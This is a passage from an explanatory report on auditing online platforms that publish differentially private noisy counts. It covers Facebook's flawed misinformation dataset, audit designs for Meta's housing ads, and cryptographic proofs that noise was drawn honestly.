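Because Facebook had published the noise levels, noise was not a credible explanation for a gap of this size. Suppose a link had 10 million viewers and the dataset left out half of them. If a researcher adds up 400 noisy counts to get the total, the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 2,228 · √400, or about 45,000. The missing 5 million would be more than 110 standard deviations. Without the published levels, noise would have been harder to rule out, though a gap of half the total would still have been suspicious.

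Still, the comparison could show only that the sources disagreed. Both came from Facebook, and outsiders had reviewed neither the report nor the records behind it. Establishing that the error was in the dataset, and what caused it, required Facebook's internal records.

A *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* says that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. Megan Squire, one of the researchers, said after a call with the company that all of the projects represented on the call were at risk and some were "completely destroyed".

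### What the corrected data changed

The correction made a moderate difference to the results of at least one study. In July 2021 Jennifer Allen and her coauthors had used the dataset to estimate what share of clicks on Facebook went to fake news. They repeated the analysis in Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The results for December 2018 were as follows.

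| Data | Fake news as a share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, with about half of US users missing | 10% |
| Corrected dataset | 7% |
| Independent Nielsen panel, only links that were in the dataset | 7% |
| Independent Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% |

This is a rare case in which outsiders could work out how much each cause contributed to a gap. The share of fake news was 7.5 points higher in the original dataset than in the full panel. Missing users accounted for 3 points, because they clicked on fake news less often than other users. The remaining 4.5 points came from the rule that a link needed about 100 public shares to be included, since people are more likely to share fake news publicly. Privacy noise contributed almost nothing. The original dataset overstated the share of fake news about fourfold, and the corrected dataset still overstated it about threefold.

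Before the correction, the researchers had a 3-point gap between the dataset and the panel that the sharing rule did not explain. Their original paper had considered innocent differences between the sources, such as whether people used phones or computers. That guess was reasonable but wrong. An auditor who finds a plausible innocent explanation should test it before accepting it.

Bailey and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that it described only the half of US users whom the data covered. They had worked on Facebook's servers and had not been allowed to keep a copy of the data, so when they noticed that the dataset had changed since its original description, they could not check exactly how. An auditor who cannot keep the data should at least save the totals from each version.

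As the case shows, researchers can use published noise levels to calculate how far a noisy count might be from the exact count in Facebook's files, but not to tell whether those files included everyone. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a study of the sharing rule, mentions another known gap in the dataset, this one in the 2019 data for India.

The case does not show that noise caused the error or that Facebook used noise to hide it. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that one researcher worried the company was undermining their work on purpose. But Allen and colleagues found that the error had made fake news look more common on Facebook than it was, which would be an odd thing for the company to do deliberately. Researchers had to get used to negative counts in the noisy data, which might have made them slower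 to question strange values, but the news reports do not suggest that this happened.

### Has a platform ever blamed the noise?

Imana and colleagues write that deviations "could be attributed" to noise, but they do not name a platform that has dismissed an audit finding this way. With the URLs dataset, Facebook admitted a mistake. The charge of plausible deniability therefore describes something a platform could do, without a documented case of one doing it.

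In the closest known example, Meta cited noise to explain why its counts of synthetic users differed from Guidehouse's. But the differences were small, and Guidehouse had not accused Meta of anything.

Facebook has used a similar defense in a dispute that did not involve privacy noise. When the journalist Kevin Roose published rankings in which far-right pages did very well, a Facebook executive, John Hegeman, replied that figures on how many people saw each post gave a different picture. Zuckerman (2021), in *What content is popular on Facebook?*, recalls Hegeman conceding that Roose's conclusions were reasonable given the data he had, and that Facebook could not share the data that would prove its point. The Washington Post editorial *Facebook says misinformation studies miss the full story. So does Facebook* (2021) describes this as a familiar pattern in which platforms call researchers'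 data flawed while withholding data they consider better.

Facebook later released some of those figures in its report on widely viewed content. When a platform publishes more data to answer its critics, it also gives them more to check, and Giglietto used this same report to find the missing users.

### Who should have to prove what

In its *Disclosures and disclaimers*, a notice to researchers, Meta warns that some of its metrics may be incomplete and says that users of Facebook and Instagram data are responsible for the accuracy of their analyses. It is fair to hold researchers responsible for their own code and assumptions, but not for omissions that only Meta can see. After the 2021 error, the social media researcher Cody Buntain said that he and his colleagues "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

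Auditors have good reason to put the burden of explaining noise on the platform, which chose the noise, has the records, and can disclose the noise scale without weakening anyone's privacy. If auditors gave the platform the benefit of the doubt whenever the scale was unknown, the platform would gain by keeping it secret.

However, the platform should not bear the whole burden of explaining a discrepancy. The auditor is responsible for some sources of the gap, and only the auditor can say how good the matching or the proxy for race was. A platform that had to explain every discrepancy might also have to hand over exact data each time, which would weaken the privacy of the people in the data.

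A sensible compromise is for each side to prove what it has the information to prove. The auditor should first show that the gap recurs and is too large for the auditor's own errors and any differences in definition to explain. If the platform then blames noise, it should state the scale of the noise and show that this scale fits both this gap and the gaps for other ads. If the platform refuses, the auditor should give its explanation no weight.

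That still would not prove misreporting, because the platform might have added the noise correctly but have a bad disclosure policy. The auditor's conclusion should depend on the question. Under a settlement like Meta's, the company has to demonstrate that it met its targets, so a reviewer who cannot explain a gap large enough to affect the result should report the target as unverified. Someone who publicly accuses a platform of tampering with its figures needs positive evidence of tampering, not just an unexplained gap.

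Outside researchers usually can't make a platform answer questions. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chair of Social Science One, responded to the 2021 error by calling for regulation that would force companies to share data securely with independent researchers. A reviewer under a settlement like Meta's is in a stronger position because a dispute over the noise scale can go to court.

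## Choosing an audit design that tolerates the noise

Auditors can avoid many disputes over noise by choosing a suitable design in advance. If the counts are large and the platform discloses how it generated the noise, auditors can answer many questions about fairness almost as well with noisy figures as with exact ones. Some of the evidence for this comes from researchers who object to the noise in Meta's housing-ad system. Other questions require exact records or independent tests, no matter how much the platform discloses about its noise.

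### How often noisy counts mislead

The most direct evidence comes from the audits that Zaccour and colleagues simulated in *Access Denied*. The reoffending model used data on 25,835 people released on parole in the state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the health insurance model used data on 221,702 low-income people in New York. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it for racial disparities on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits.

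The researchers compared three levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor receives only a confusion matrix for each group, a table counting the right and wrong predictions of each kind. At the next, the auditor has individual records and the model's predictions. At the third, the auditor has the records but no predictions, and has to rebuild the model. The researchers added Laplace noise to the confusion matrices, with a sensitivity of 1 and ε from 0.01 to 10.

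The table shows how often the noisy result fell within the 95% interval that the auditor would have calculated from all the exact data. It covers versions of the tests that the researchers altered to create a large disparity. The published results for small disparities are identical for samples of 1,000 and 5,000, which looks like a copying error.

| Model | People in the audit | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
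|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Reoffending | 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Reoffending | 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Health insurance | 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Health insurance | 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Health insurance | 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

When the audit used all of its data, noise at ε = 0.5 did not visibly worsen the results, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 2.8 people and most counts were in the hundreds or thousands. The results for 1,000 people look much worse, largely because the sample is small. Even when the researchers drew about 2,000 people from the insurance data and added no noise, the result fell within the interval only 20% of the time.

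A result outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues found that even with 1,000 people, noise at ε = 0.5 was very unlikely to make an auditor misread a disparity. This is less reassuring for small disparities than for large ones. When the true gap between Black and white parolees was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a gap in the wrong direction even without privacy noise.

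Some other ways of protecting privacy were much more misleading. The researchers tested synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones. One well-known generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which the groups appeared to fare equally even when the real disparity was large. If a platform offers either synthetic records or noisy counts, an auditor should take the noisy counts.

Aggregate data has already been enough to support a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only confusion matrices, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Zaccour and colleagues also cite a 2024 audit of recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion in which the companies answered the auditors' queries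 with differentially private totals.

The simulations assume that the publisher calculates the counts correctly and adds the noise it says it adds. They also assume that the auditor has people's actual race and the true outcomes, and compares only two groups. The researchers recommend that organizations tell auditors epsilon and the sample size.

Meta's housing-ad figures differ from the simulations in nearly all these respects. Meta estimates race, compares four groups and has not published epsilon. It also adds noise to every batch of impressions, whereas the simulations added it once. Over 20 batches, the total noise at ε = 0.5 per batch is as large as the noise from a single draw at ε = 0.11. The simulations are good evidence that a platform could publish useful noisy figures, but they do not show that Meta's are useful.

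### Asking the platform to run the test

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023), propose that platforms build differential privacy into a service for auditors. They want auditors to test the relevance estimator, the algorithm that predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post or ad and so helps decide who sees it. An audit would have four steps:

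1. The auditor recruits volunteers, sorts them into demographic groups, and uploads the lists with a trial ad.
2. The platform calculates how relevant the ad is to each volunteer.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε to every count, and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor checks whether the scores differ between groups.

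The noise is there because a score can reveal something private about a person. If the platform rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled or care for someone who is.

The researchers calculated how many more volunteers the noise would require for a job ad. The auditor compares qualified people in each group and tolerates a difference of at most α in the share who receive any particular score. If G is the number of groups, Y the number of possible scores and q the acceptable chance of a misleading result, the number of qualified people needed in each group is

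without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) · ln(2GY/q)

with noise: n ≥ (8/α²) · ln(3GY/q).

For two groups, 100 scores, α = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, about 4.2 times as many. This factor stays close to 4 for realistic settings and cannot exceed 6.34.

Most of this increase comes from the way the proof handles error. The measured share for each group can be off by up to α/2, or 10 points. The proof allows 5 points for sampling error and 5 for privacy noise. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving its allowance quadruples the required sample. The even split works for any ε above α/2, but it requires a larger sample than necessary when the noise is small. At ε = 1, the auditor could allow 8.4 points for sampling error and 1.6 for noise, and the same method would then require only about 650 people per group.

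This design avoids several problems with test ads. The auditor knows each volunteer's group, so doesn't need a proxy such as location. If volunteers supply their usernames, the platform can find all of their accounts. Competing advertisers cannot affect the result, because the platform calculates the scores without running an auction.

For the same reason, the audit would not show who sees an ad. Meta adjusts bids for housing ads during the auction, so testing relevance scores alone could not show whether the company had met its coverage targets. The proposal is also theoretical, and the researchers left implementation of the service to future work with a platform.

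The platform would also have to run the same algorithm for the auditor as for everyone else and report the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues call this a strong assumption and defend it partly by pointing to the penalties Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules. But Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognize laboratory tests and cheated for years, until independent researchers measured emissions on the road. A platform that knows which queries come from auditors could cheat in the same way.

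### Formal noise and ad hoc measures

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) recommended differential privacy to platforms. They ran job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and used viewers' locations to infer their gender, but LinkedIn's reports left out counties with fewer than three impressions.

That rule hid a lot of data. One LinkedIn ad for delivery drivers at Domino's had 806 impressions, 332 of them in unreported counties. Men accounted for 51% of the other 474. Men's share of all 806 could in principle have been anywhere from 30% to 71%, although the researchers argued that the missing counties probably did not distort their conclusions much.

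Suppose LinkedIn had instead released a noisy count for each of North Carolina's 100 counties, with ε = 1 per impression and negative counts left in. If half the counties represented men and half women, the noise would typically have moved the male share by only about 1 percentage point. The auditor could have calculated the typical error in advance.

Ad hoc rules can also be easy to defeat. LinkedIn withheld the size of audiences under 300, but the researchers worked out smaller sizes by combining targeting options in repeated queries and subtracting the results. They advised platforms to replace ad hoc rules, where possible, with rigorous techniques whose effect on statistical tests auditors can analyze precisely.

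The group's 2025 criticism of Meta is compatible with this advice, because Imana and colleagues object mainly to undisclosed and unexplained noise. But they raise one concern that disclosure alone would not settle, which is that noise can distort measurements more for some groups than for others.

The line between formal and ad hoc methods is also not sharp. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken (III)* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) shows that a form of data swapping similar to the one in the 2010 US census can satisfy a version of differential privacy, though it leaves many totals exact. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) found that swapping and the 2020 census algorithm produced errors of roughly similar size. For an auditor, the main advantage of the newer method is its openness, which a platform gives up if it keeps its settings secret.

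### Correcting for noise of a known size

When the platform discloses the size of the noise, an auditor can often remove the bias it causes. Evans and King developed such corrections for Facebook's URLs dataset. They warn that noise can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or reverse its sign.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many more inquiries a housing ad brings in for each additional impression to Hispanic users. Advertisers supply exact inquiry counts for several hundred ads, and the platform supplies noisy impression counts. The noisy counts have a standard deviation of 50 across ads, and the platform has disclosed that the noise has a standard deviation of 30. The variance of the true counts is therefore 50² − 30², or 1,600.

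An ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.28 inquiries per 100 impressions. As in Gong's example, the noise has shrunk the slope by the ratio of the true variance to the observed variance, here 1,600/2,500. The auditor reverses this and gets 1.28 · 2,500/1,600 = 2.0. The margin of error grows by at least the same factor, because the correction removes the bias but cannot recover the information lost to the noise.

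If the platform had disclosed only that the standard deviation of its noise was between 0 and 45, the corrected slope could be anywhere from 1.28 to 6.7.

Auditors do not have to program the corrections themselves. *Introduction to PrivacyUnbiased* presents an R package that implements Evans and King's methods, and Facebook adapted the package for Python. Facebook's guide to the Python version, *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, warns that models could return biased results if researchers do not account for the noise.

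A similar subtraction can correct for the apparent skew that noise creates in balanced ads. Suppose an auditor squares the gap between each ad's eligible and delivered Hispanic shares, and the squares average 64 over 400 ads. That suggests a typical skew of 8 points. Noise with a standard deviation of 6.3 points would account for about 40 of the 64, leaving 24, which corresponds to a typical skew of 4.9 points. The correction works only with unclamped counts, and it doesn't identify which ads were skewed.

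No such correction can restore data that the platform left out, such as the half of US users missing from the URLs dataset.

### Why small groups suffer larger errors

Since the noise is equally large for every group, it matters most for small ones. At ε = 0.1, its standard deviation of about 14 impressions is 0.7% of a group with 2,000 impressions but 28% of a group with 50.

Research on the 2020 US census shows the effect in real data. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (2022) used census populations to estimate how many premature deaths to expect in each Massachusetts census tract (usually a few thousand residents). The percentage errors varied much more for Black residents than for white residents, because most tracts have few Black residents. Early test versions of the census algorithm also tended to underestimate the figures for Black residents.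 A later version with a larger epsilon removed that bias, but the errors still varied more for Black residents than for white residents.

The noise mattered little for larger populations. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) found errors well under 1% for the vast majority of the legislative districts it examined. The largest error was 2.14%, or 301 people, in a district of the Rhode Island House of Representatives.

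Adjusting counts after adding noise can cause more lasting errors than the noise itself. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) warns that the Census Bureau's complex adjustments cause non-random local errors that can add up within a district. But *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) points out that clamping, which raises small groups' counts the most, can help minorities when an agency uses the counts to decide how many people to survey in each group.

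Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) rejects the claim that the 2020 census algorithm undercounts minorities. It argues that voting rights depend on a minority's share of the total population, not on the percentage error in its own count. It also notes that the census undercounted Hispanic people by a net of about 5% for reasons unrelated to privacy.

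In delivery variance, every group's share has the same denominator, so an error of 14 impressions changes a small group's share as much as a large group's. But if an auditor measures the percentage of Black applicants a model rejected, the denominator is the number of Black applicants, so an error of a given size changes the percentage more when there are fewer of them.

An auditor can reduce the effect of the noise on small groups by combining them, covering a longer period or recruiting more people from them. Recruiting more people is easy in a platform-supported audit, where the auditor chooses the lists. The platform could also use a larger epsilon for small groups, but their members would have weaker privacy. Zaccour and colleagues note that people who belong to several minorities may need privacy the most.

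### Exact data and the EU's rules

Noise is not a problem if the auditor can see exact records. The platform might supply them under a confidentiality contract or in a secure room, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyze data but from which they can take only approved results.

Exact records can still be incomplete. Zaccour and colleagues simulated this by deleting 1% of the values of the model's five most important inputs, only for the disadvantaged group. The share of results within the expected interval fell to 72% when the auditor had the model's predictions and to 25% when the auditor had to rebuild the model. An auditor in a secure room still needs an outside source to check whether the platform has loaded everything. Having a regulator or nonprofit hold the data may help, since the platform then cannot change them unnoticed after delivery.

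The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU. According to Zaccour and colleagues, platforms should anonymize personal data or replace names with codes, unless this would make the research impossible. The act also requires yearly independent audits, for which platforms must give their auditors all relevant data. The privacy protections apply to what the platforms publish afterwards.

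The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on October 29, 2025. The national regulator that handles a request sets the conditions of access, which can include a secure room, and researchers have to show that they can protect the data. The rules do not set an epsilon, so whether noise is acceptable depends on the study.

A researcher should therefore calculate in the application how much noise the study can tolerate. If the study has to detect a 2-point difference in a single ad with 1,000 impressions, that difference is 20 impressions, and noise with a standard deviation above 10 would probably hide it. The researcher could then argue that the law's exception applies. EU data protection law supports this argument to some extent because, as Zaccour and colleagues stress, it requires data to be adequate for their purpose as well as limited to what is necessary.

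None of this would help someone auditing housing ads in the US, because the act covers risks in the EU. But future settlements could follow the act's model and require the platform to justify any noise in the reviewer's data.

### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do large groups fare differently across many ads or decisions? | Noisy totals with a disclosed noise scale | The platform chooses what to count |
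| Does the relevance estimator favor one group? | A platform-supported audit | The platform knows it is a test |
| Who actually sees a particular ad? | Independent test ads | Cost, and proxies for race |
| Does a model harm a small group? | Exact records, or a sample with enough people from that group | Weaker privacy, or difficulty recruiting |
| Why do two figures disagree? | Exact records in a secure room | The records may be incomplete |
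| Did the platform meet a legal target? | A combination | Needs a settlement or law |

Independent tests are the only design in the table that doesn't need the platform's cooperation. They are affordable but slow. The 2021 job-ad study by Imana and colleagues cost close to $5,000 and took several months, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000. Independent tests can show that a platform treats groups differently, but they cannot produce a company-wide percentage.

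For Meta's housing ads, a reviewer could combine three designs. The reviewer would keep receiving noisy counts for every ad, with the noise settings disclosed, and use them to calculate coverage. The reviewer would also examine the exact counts for 1,600 randomly chosen ads in a secure room. These would give the true coverage for estimated race to within about 2 points. In the fifth compliance report, Meta exceeded its targets for estimated race by at least 3.7 points, so a sample of this size could have confirmed that noise was not the reason Meta passed. The exact counts for all the other ads could stay private.

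The sample would be of little use if Meta had left ads off the list. The reviewer could therefore buy 60 housing ads through ordinary accounts, at $20 each ($1,200 in total), without telling Meta, and later check whether all of them were on the list. If Meta had left out 5% of ads at random, the chance that all 60 would appear would be about 5%. But a platform that wanted to improve its results would leave out the most skewed ads, so the reviewer should include some whose delivery is likely to be skewed.

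## Checking that the noise was drawn honestly

A disclosed noise scale is useful only if the platform drew its noise at that scale. A platform could announce Laplace noise with a scale of 2 and then redraw the noise until it liked the result. It could also add 40 to every count and then add noise as promised. The usual tests of differential privacy software would miss both tricks. A cryptographic proof can rule them out, though it can't show that the platform's records were accurate.

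### Tests for too little noise

Researchers usually test a differentially private system by attacking it. They run it on two datasets that differ in one record and try to tell from the output which dataset it used. If ε is 1, δ is zero and the two datasets are equally likely, no one can expect to guess correctly more than e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the time. A tester who is right in 900 of 1,000 independent attempts has shown that ε is at least about 2. This is a lower bound because a better guesser might have been right more often.

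A platform's auditor worries that the platform added too much noise, while a privacy test checks for too little by trying to guess which of two datasets produced an output. Noise a hundred times larger than announced makes guessing harder, so the system passes easily. The test also misses a platform that adds 40 to every count, because this shifts the outputs for both datasets by the same amount and leaves them just as hard to tell apart.

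The tests can be weak even at finding privacy failures. A thorough attack takes hundreds or thousands of runs, so testers of machine-learning systems sometimes alter many records at once and run the system only once. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that this shortcut can miss a failure when the system exposes only a few people, when it exposes them only on rare runs, or when the effects of the altered records interfere with one another.

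Interference is a serious problem for counts. Suppose a tester includes each of 1,000 impressions with a probability of one half, and the platform releases the count without noise. The tester's best strategy is to guess "included" for every impression if the count is above 500 and "left out" for every impression if it is below. These guesses will be right about 51% of the time, so the test would find almost no privacy loss even though the count has no protection.

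In *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, Shi and Ma (2025) study testers who see only a system's outputs, and design a test that limits false alarms, meaning the chance of failing a system that is private. But they prove that any test that limits false alarms to 5% will pass some systems with serious violations at least 95% of the time, however many outputs the tester collects. A violation could, for instance, lie in a pattern of digits that the tester doesn't know to look for. Testers can do much better if they assume the noise belongs to a well-behaved family, such as Laplace noise with a fixed scale.

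Testers find more bugs when they can see the code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Its tool runs a program on one dataset, records every noisy result, and then reuses those results when it runs the program on a neighboring dataset. If anything else in the program changes between the two runs, private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether the figures going into the noise step differ between the runs by more than the declared sensitivity. In one library, two steps each used the full privacy budget, but the program reported only one of them. In another, the noise scale could become zero.

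One bug, an error in an accounting formula in the SmartNoise SQL library, instead made the library overstate the privacy loss, which could lead users to add more noise than they needed. The tool found it by comparing the reported loss with its own estimate. Of all the findings in these studies, this is the closest to an auditor's concern about excessive noise. However, the tool needs access to the code and control over the random numbers the code uses, and it does not yet work on programs that run across many machines.

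An auditor with the same access could test directly whether the noise was drawn honestly. If the auditor submits a known count 10,000 times, Laplace noise with a scale of 2 should average within about 0.06 of zero and have a standard deviation close to 2.8. This test would expose a constant shift or an inflated scale, but not a platform that runs correct code several times and publishes the result it prefers.

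### Proving that one figure is honest

Biswas and Cormode designed a protocol that uses two cryptographic tools to check the noise in one particular count while keeping that noise secret.

The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a number x, the publisher picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^x · h^r,

where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Nobody can work out x from C. The publisher also cannot open C later as a different number, unless it can find the exponent that turns g into h. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which is impractical to solve on today's computers in a well-chosen group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents:

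(g^x · h^r) · (g^y · h^s) = g^(x+y) · h^(r+s).

An auditor can therefore add up sealed numbers without opening any of them.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a commitment contains either 0 or 1.

Suppose a publisher wants to release a noisy count of how many people answered yes to a question.

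1. Each person commits to 1 for yes or 0 for no and posts the commitment publicly. They give the publisher the answer and the random number r, and prove that the answer is 0 or 1, so that nobody can count as 50 people.
2. The publisher picks a long list of secret bits, commits to each of them, and proves that each is 0 or 1.
3. The publisher and the auditor make an equally long list of public coins. For each coin, both pick a random number and commit to it, and only then do they reveal the numbers. The sum determines whether the coin is 0 or 1, so the coin is fair if at least one of them chose at random.
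4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the publisher flips its secret bit. It leaves the other bits alone.
5. The publisher adds the resulting bits to the true count and publishes the total, together with the matching total of the random numbers inside the commitments.
6. The auditor flips the same bits inside their commitments. This is possible without opening them, because dividing a commitment to 1 by a commitment to v gives a commitment to 1 − v. The auditor then multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the product is a commitment to the published total.

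The publisher must choose its secret bits before it knows the coins. Suppose it wants a high count and starts its list with 1, 1, 1, 1. If the coins are 1, 0, 1, 0, the bits become 0, 1, 0, 1. Because the coins are fair, each final bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the publisher chose. The auditor knows the coins but not the original bits, so the final bits stay secret. If the publisher adds 40 to the total, the auditor's last check fails.

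The noise is the number of ones among n fair coins, which follows a binomial distribution. Its average is n/2, which anyone can subtract, and its standard deviation is √n/2. Biswas and Cormode use the formula

ε = 10 · √(ln(2/δ) / n).

For ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, ln(2/δ) is about 14.5, so the publisher needs 100 · 14.5, or about 1,450 coins. The resulting noise has a standard deviation of √1,450/2, or about 19, compared with only 1.4 for Laplace noise at the same ε. However, binomial noise from 1,450 coins can never exceed 725 in either direction, whereas a publisher can in principle attribute a gap of any size to Laplace noise.

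### What the protocol assumes and costs

Biswas and Cormode also prove that no protocol of this kind can be secure against both a publisher and an auditor with unlimited computing power. Either the publisher could fake the noise, or the auditor could learn something the noise should hide. No commitment can both perfectly hide its contents and perfectly prevent the publisher from changing them. If a commitment reveals nothing about the value sealed inside, other values would fit it equally well, and a powerful enough publisher could find them. This limit matters little in practice, because much of everyday cryptography also relies on problems that are solvable in principle but would take too much computing power.

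In practice, the check also depends on someone supplying honest coins. If the publisher and the auditor collude, they can choose the coins together, and a later reader will not be able to tell. A public randomness beacon, such as NIST's, which publishes timestamped random numbers, could prevent this. The publisher would commit to its secret bits first, then take the coins from the beacon's next release.

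The auditor also has to count failed attempts, because once the coins are public, the publisher knows the noise and could reject an unfavorable draw by claiming that its computer crashed. If it can restart whenever it likes, it has about a 50% chance of getting noise at least one standard deviation in its favor within four attempts. Biswas and Cormode point out that the other party can easily detect an early exit and ignore the output, but that is enough only if the publisher cannot try again.

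They used a single core of an Apple M1 computer to measure how much computation one count for a million people took. With ε = 0.095 and a δ of one in 10 billion, the count required 262,144 coins.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Auditor checks that every person's input is 0 or 1 | 169 seconds |
| Publisher commits to its secret bits and proves that each is 0 or 1 | 53 seconds |
| Auditor checks those proofs | 45 seconds |
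| Both make the public coins | 33 seconds |
| Publisher adds everything up | 0.08 seconds |
| Auditor checks the total | 0.19 seconds |

The whole process takes about five minutes. The noise accounts for 131 seconds of that, or about half a millisecond per coin. At this rate, proving the noise in four group counts for each of 10,000 ads, with ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, would take about 34 days on one core. The work is easy to divide, so 40 cores could finish it in less than a day. A large platform could manage that for a report due every four months.

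### Faster proofs with less noise

Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms*, designed a similar system with regulation in mind. They mention Meta's settlement and warn that excessive noise "may serve as a means to evade effective scrutiny". They also argue that Biswas and Cormode's definition of a successful proof is impossible to meet when there is only one publisher. That definition requires the auditor to catch any output that differs from the correct one, but a random procedure has no single correct output. Bell and colleagues instead require the chance of catching a publisher to match how far its noise departs from the promised distribution.

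Their formula also needs far fewer coins:

n ≥ 8 · ln(2/δ) / ε².

For ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, that is 117 coins instead of about 1,450, and the standard deviation falls from 19 to 5.4. Both systems use the same kind of noise, and the larger number of coins comes from a more cautious formula.

Most of the work in this system happens before anyone asks a question. A third party, which Bell and colleagues call a public registrar, checks the publisher's commitments to the data and the noise without seeing either. Analysts can then check each answer on their own. In a test on 7,000 census records, where the analyst did the registrar's job, answering a query took about 2 milliseconds and checking the answer took 38 microseconds.

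Someone other than the publisher still has to provide the coins. In many cryptographic proofs, the prover can replace the other party's random numbers with a scrambled version of its own messages, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Bell and colleagues show that this is unsafe for proving that noise was drawn honestly. A publisher could try different lists of secret bits until the scrambling produced the coins it wanted, and each attempt would give a valid proof.

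*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) extends the idea to data spread over several servers. Sun and He point out that servers can collude even if each one's noise looks right on its own. If two servers add the same noise, the total noise has a standard deviation 1.4 times what it should be. If one adds the opposite of the other's noise, the total has no noise.

Sun and He's system proves that noise was drawn from a discrete Laplace distribution, which gives whole numbers. Biswas and Cormode had left Laplace noise as an open problem. The publisher generates many bits from a short random seed and proves that it did so correctly. At the same level of privacy, the system produced proofs up to 400,000 times faster than the binomial protocol, with a tenth to a fifth of the error. The improvement is most useful at very small ε, where the binomial protocol can take more than 30 minutes for a single count. Sun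 and He also cut the data sent and the computation needed to check proofs for randomized response by a factor of up to 5,000.

Newer work mostly applies these techniques to other problems. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses committed noise to let the public check that a developer trained a model privately. *PAC to the Future* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to PAC privacy, a related method that calculates how little noise is enough, and notes that the proofs require a lot of computation. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each person adds noise to their own data using randomness that both they and the server contribute to. This protects the server from people who send false noise, so it wouldn't help someone auditing the server.

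### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers the noise and the arithmetic, but only for the inputs the publisher committed to. If a platform deletes its most skewed ads and then commits to the rest, every check will still pass. A proof would not have revealed the missing users in Facebook's URLs dataset either.

In Biswas and Cormode's protocol, people commit to their own answers, so a publisher can't drop someone without being caught. On Facebook, Meta records the ad impressions, estimates each user's race and would make the commitments itself. Meta's proof would therefore be weaker than the paper's, even with the same mathematics.

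Cebere and colleagues also point out that a proof shows only that a publisher followed its stated method, not that the method is right. A publisher could declare a sensitivity of 1 for people who can appear 20 times and still produce a valid proof.

For Meta's housing-ad report, a complete proof would have to cover much more than a single noisy sum.

| Part of the system | What Meta would have to prove | Main difficulty |
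|---|---|---|
| Impression log | It has not changed the log since committing to it | The log may have been wrong from the start |
| Race estimates | It applied BISG correctly to each surname and area | Requires more than addition |
| Unknown users and very small days | It left out or postponed impressions only where the rules allow | Many separate conditions |
| Sample of the eligible audience | It chose up to 6,000 users at random | It does not store the full audience |
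| Batches | Every impression is in exactly one batch, with one noise draw per batch | Noise and cost grow with the number of batches |
| Clamping | Nothing, if the reviewer receives the counts from before clamping | None |
| Delivery variance and coverage | Nothing, because the reviewer can recalculate them | None |

BISG is probably the hardest part to prove. It multiplies the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to a group by the share of that group living in the person's area. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%, and Meta applies its 50% threshold. Zero-knowledge proofs can handle multiplication and comparison, but Bell and colleagues consider that general-purpose proofs require too much computation for wide use. Even a complete proof would show only that Meta had used the tables correctly. The user's surname could still be out of date, or the estimate could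 still differ from their actual race. A more sensible approach would be to test the race estimates on synthetic users, as Guidehouse did, and use the proof only for the counting and the noise.

Batching could make it counterproductive to prove that the noise was drawn honestly. In the earlier example of an ad with 1,000 impressions in 20 batches, Laplace noise at ε = 1 per batch had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points. With Biswas and Cormode's formula and a δ of one in a million, the binomial noise would have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. An auditor who found a gap of 8 points would know that the noise was honest, but could no longer tell whether the noise explained the gap. Bell and colleagues' formula would reduce the standard deviation to 2.4 points, and discrete Laplace noise would bring it back to about 0.6.

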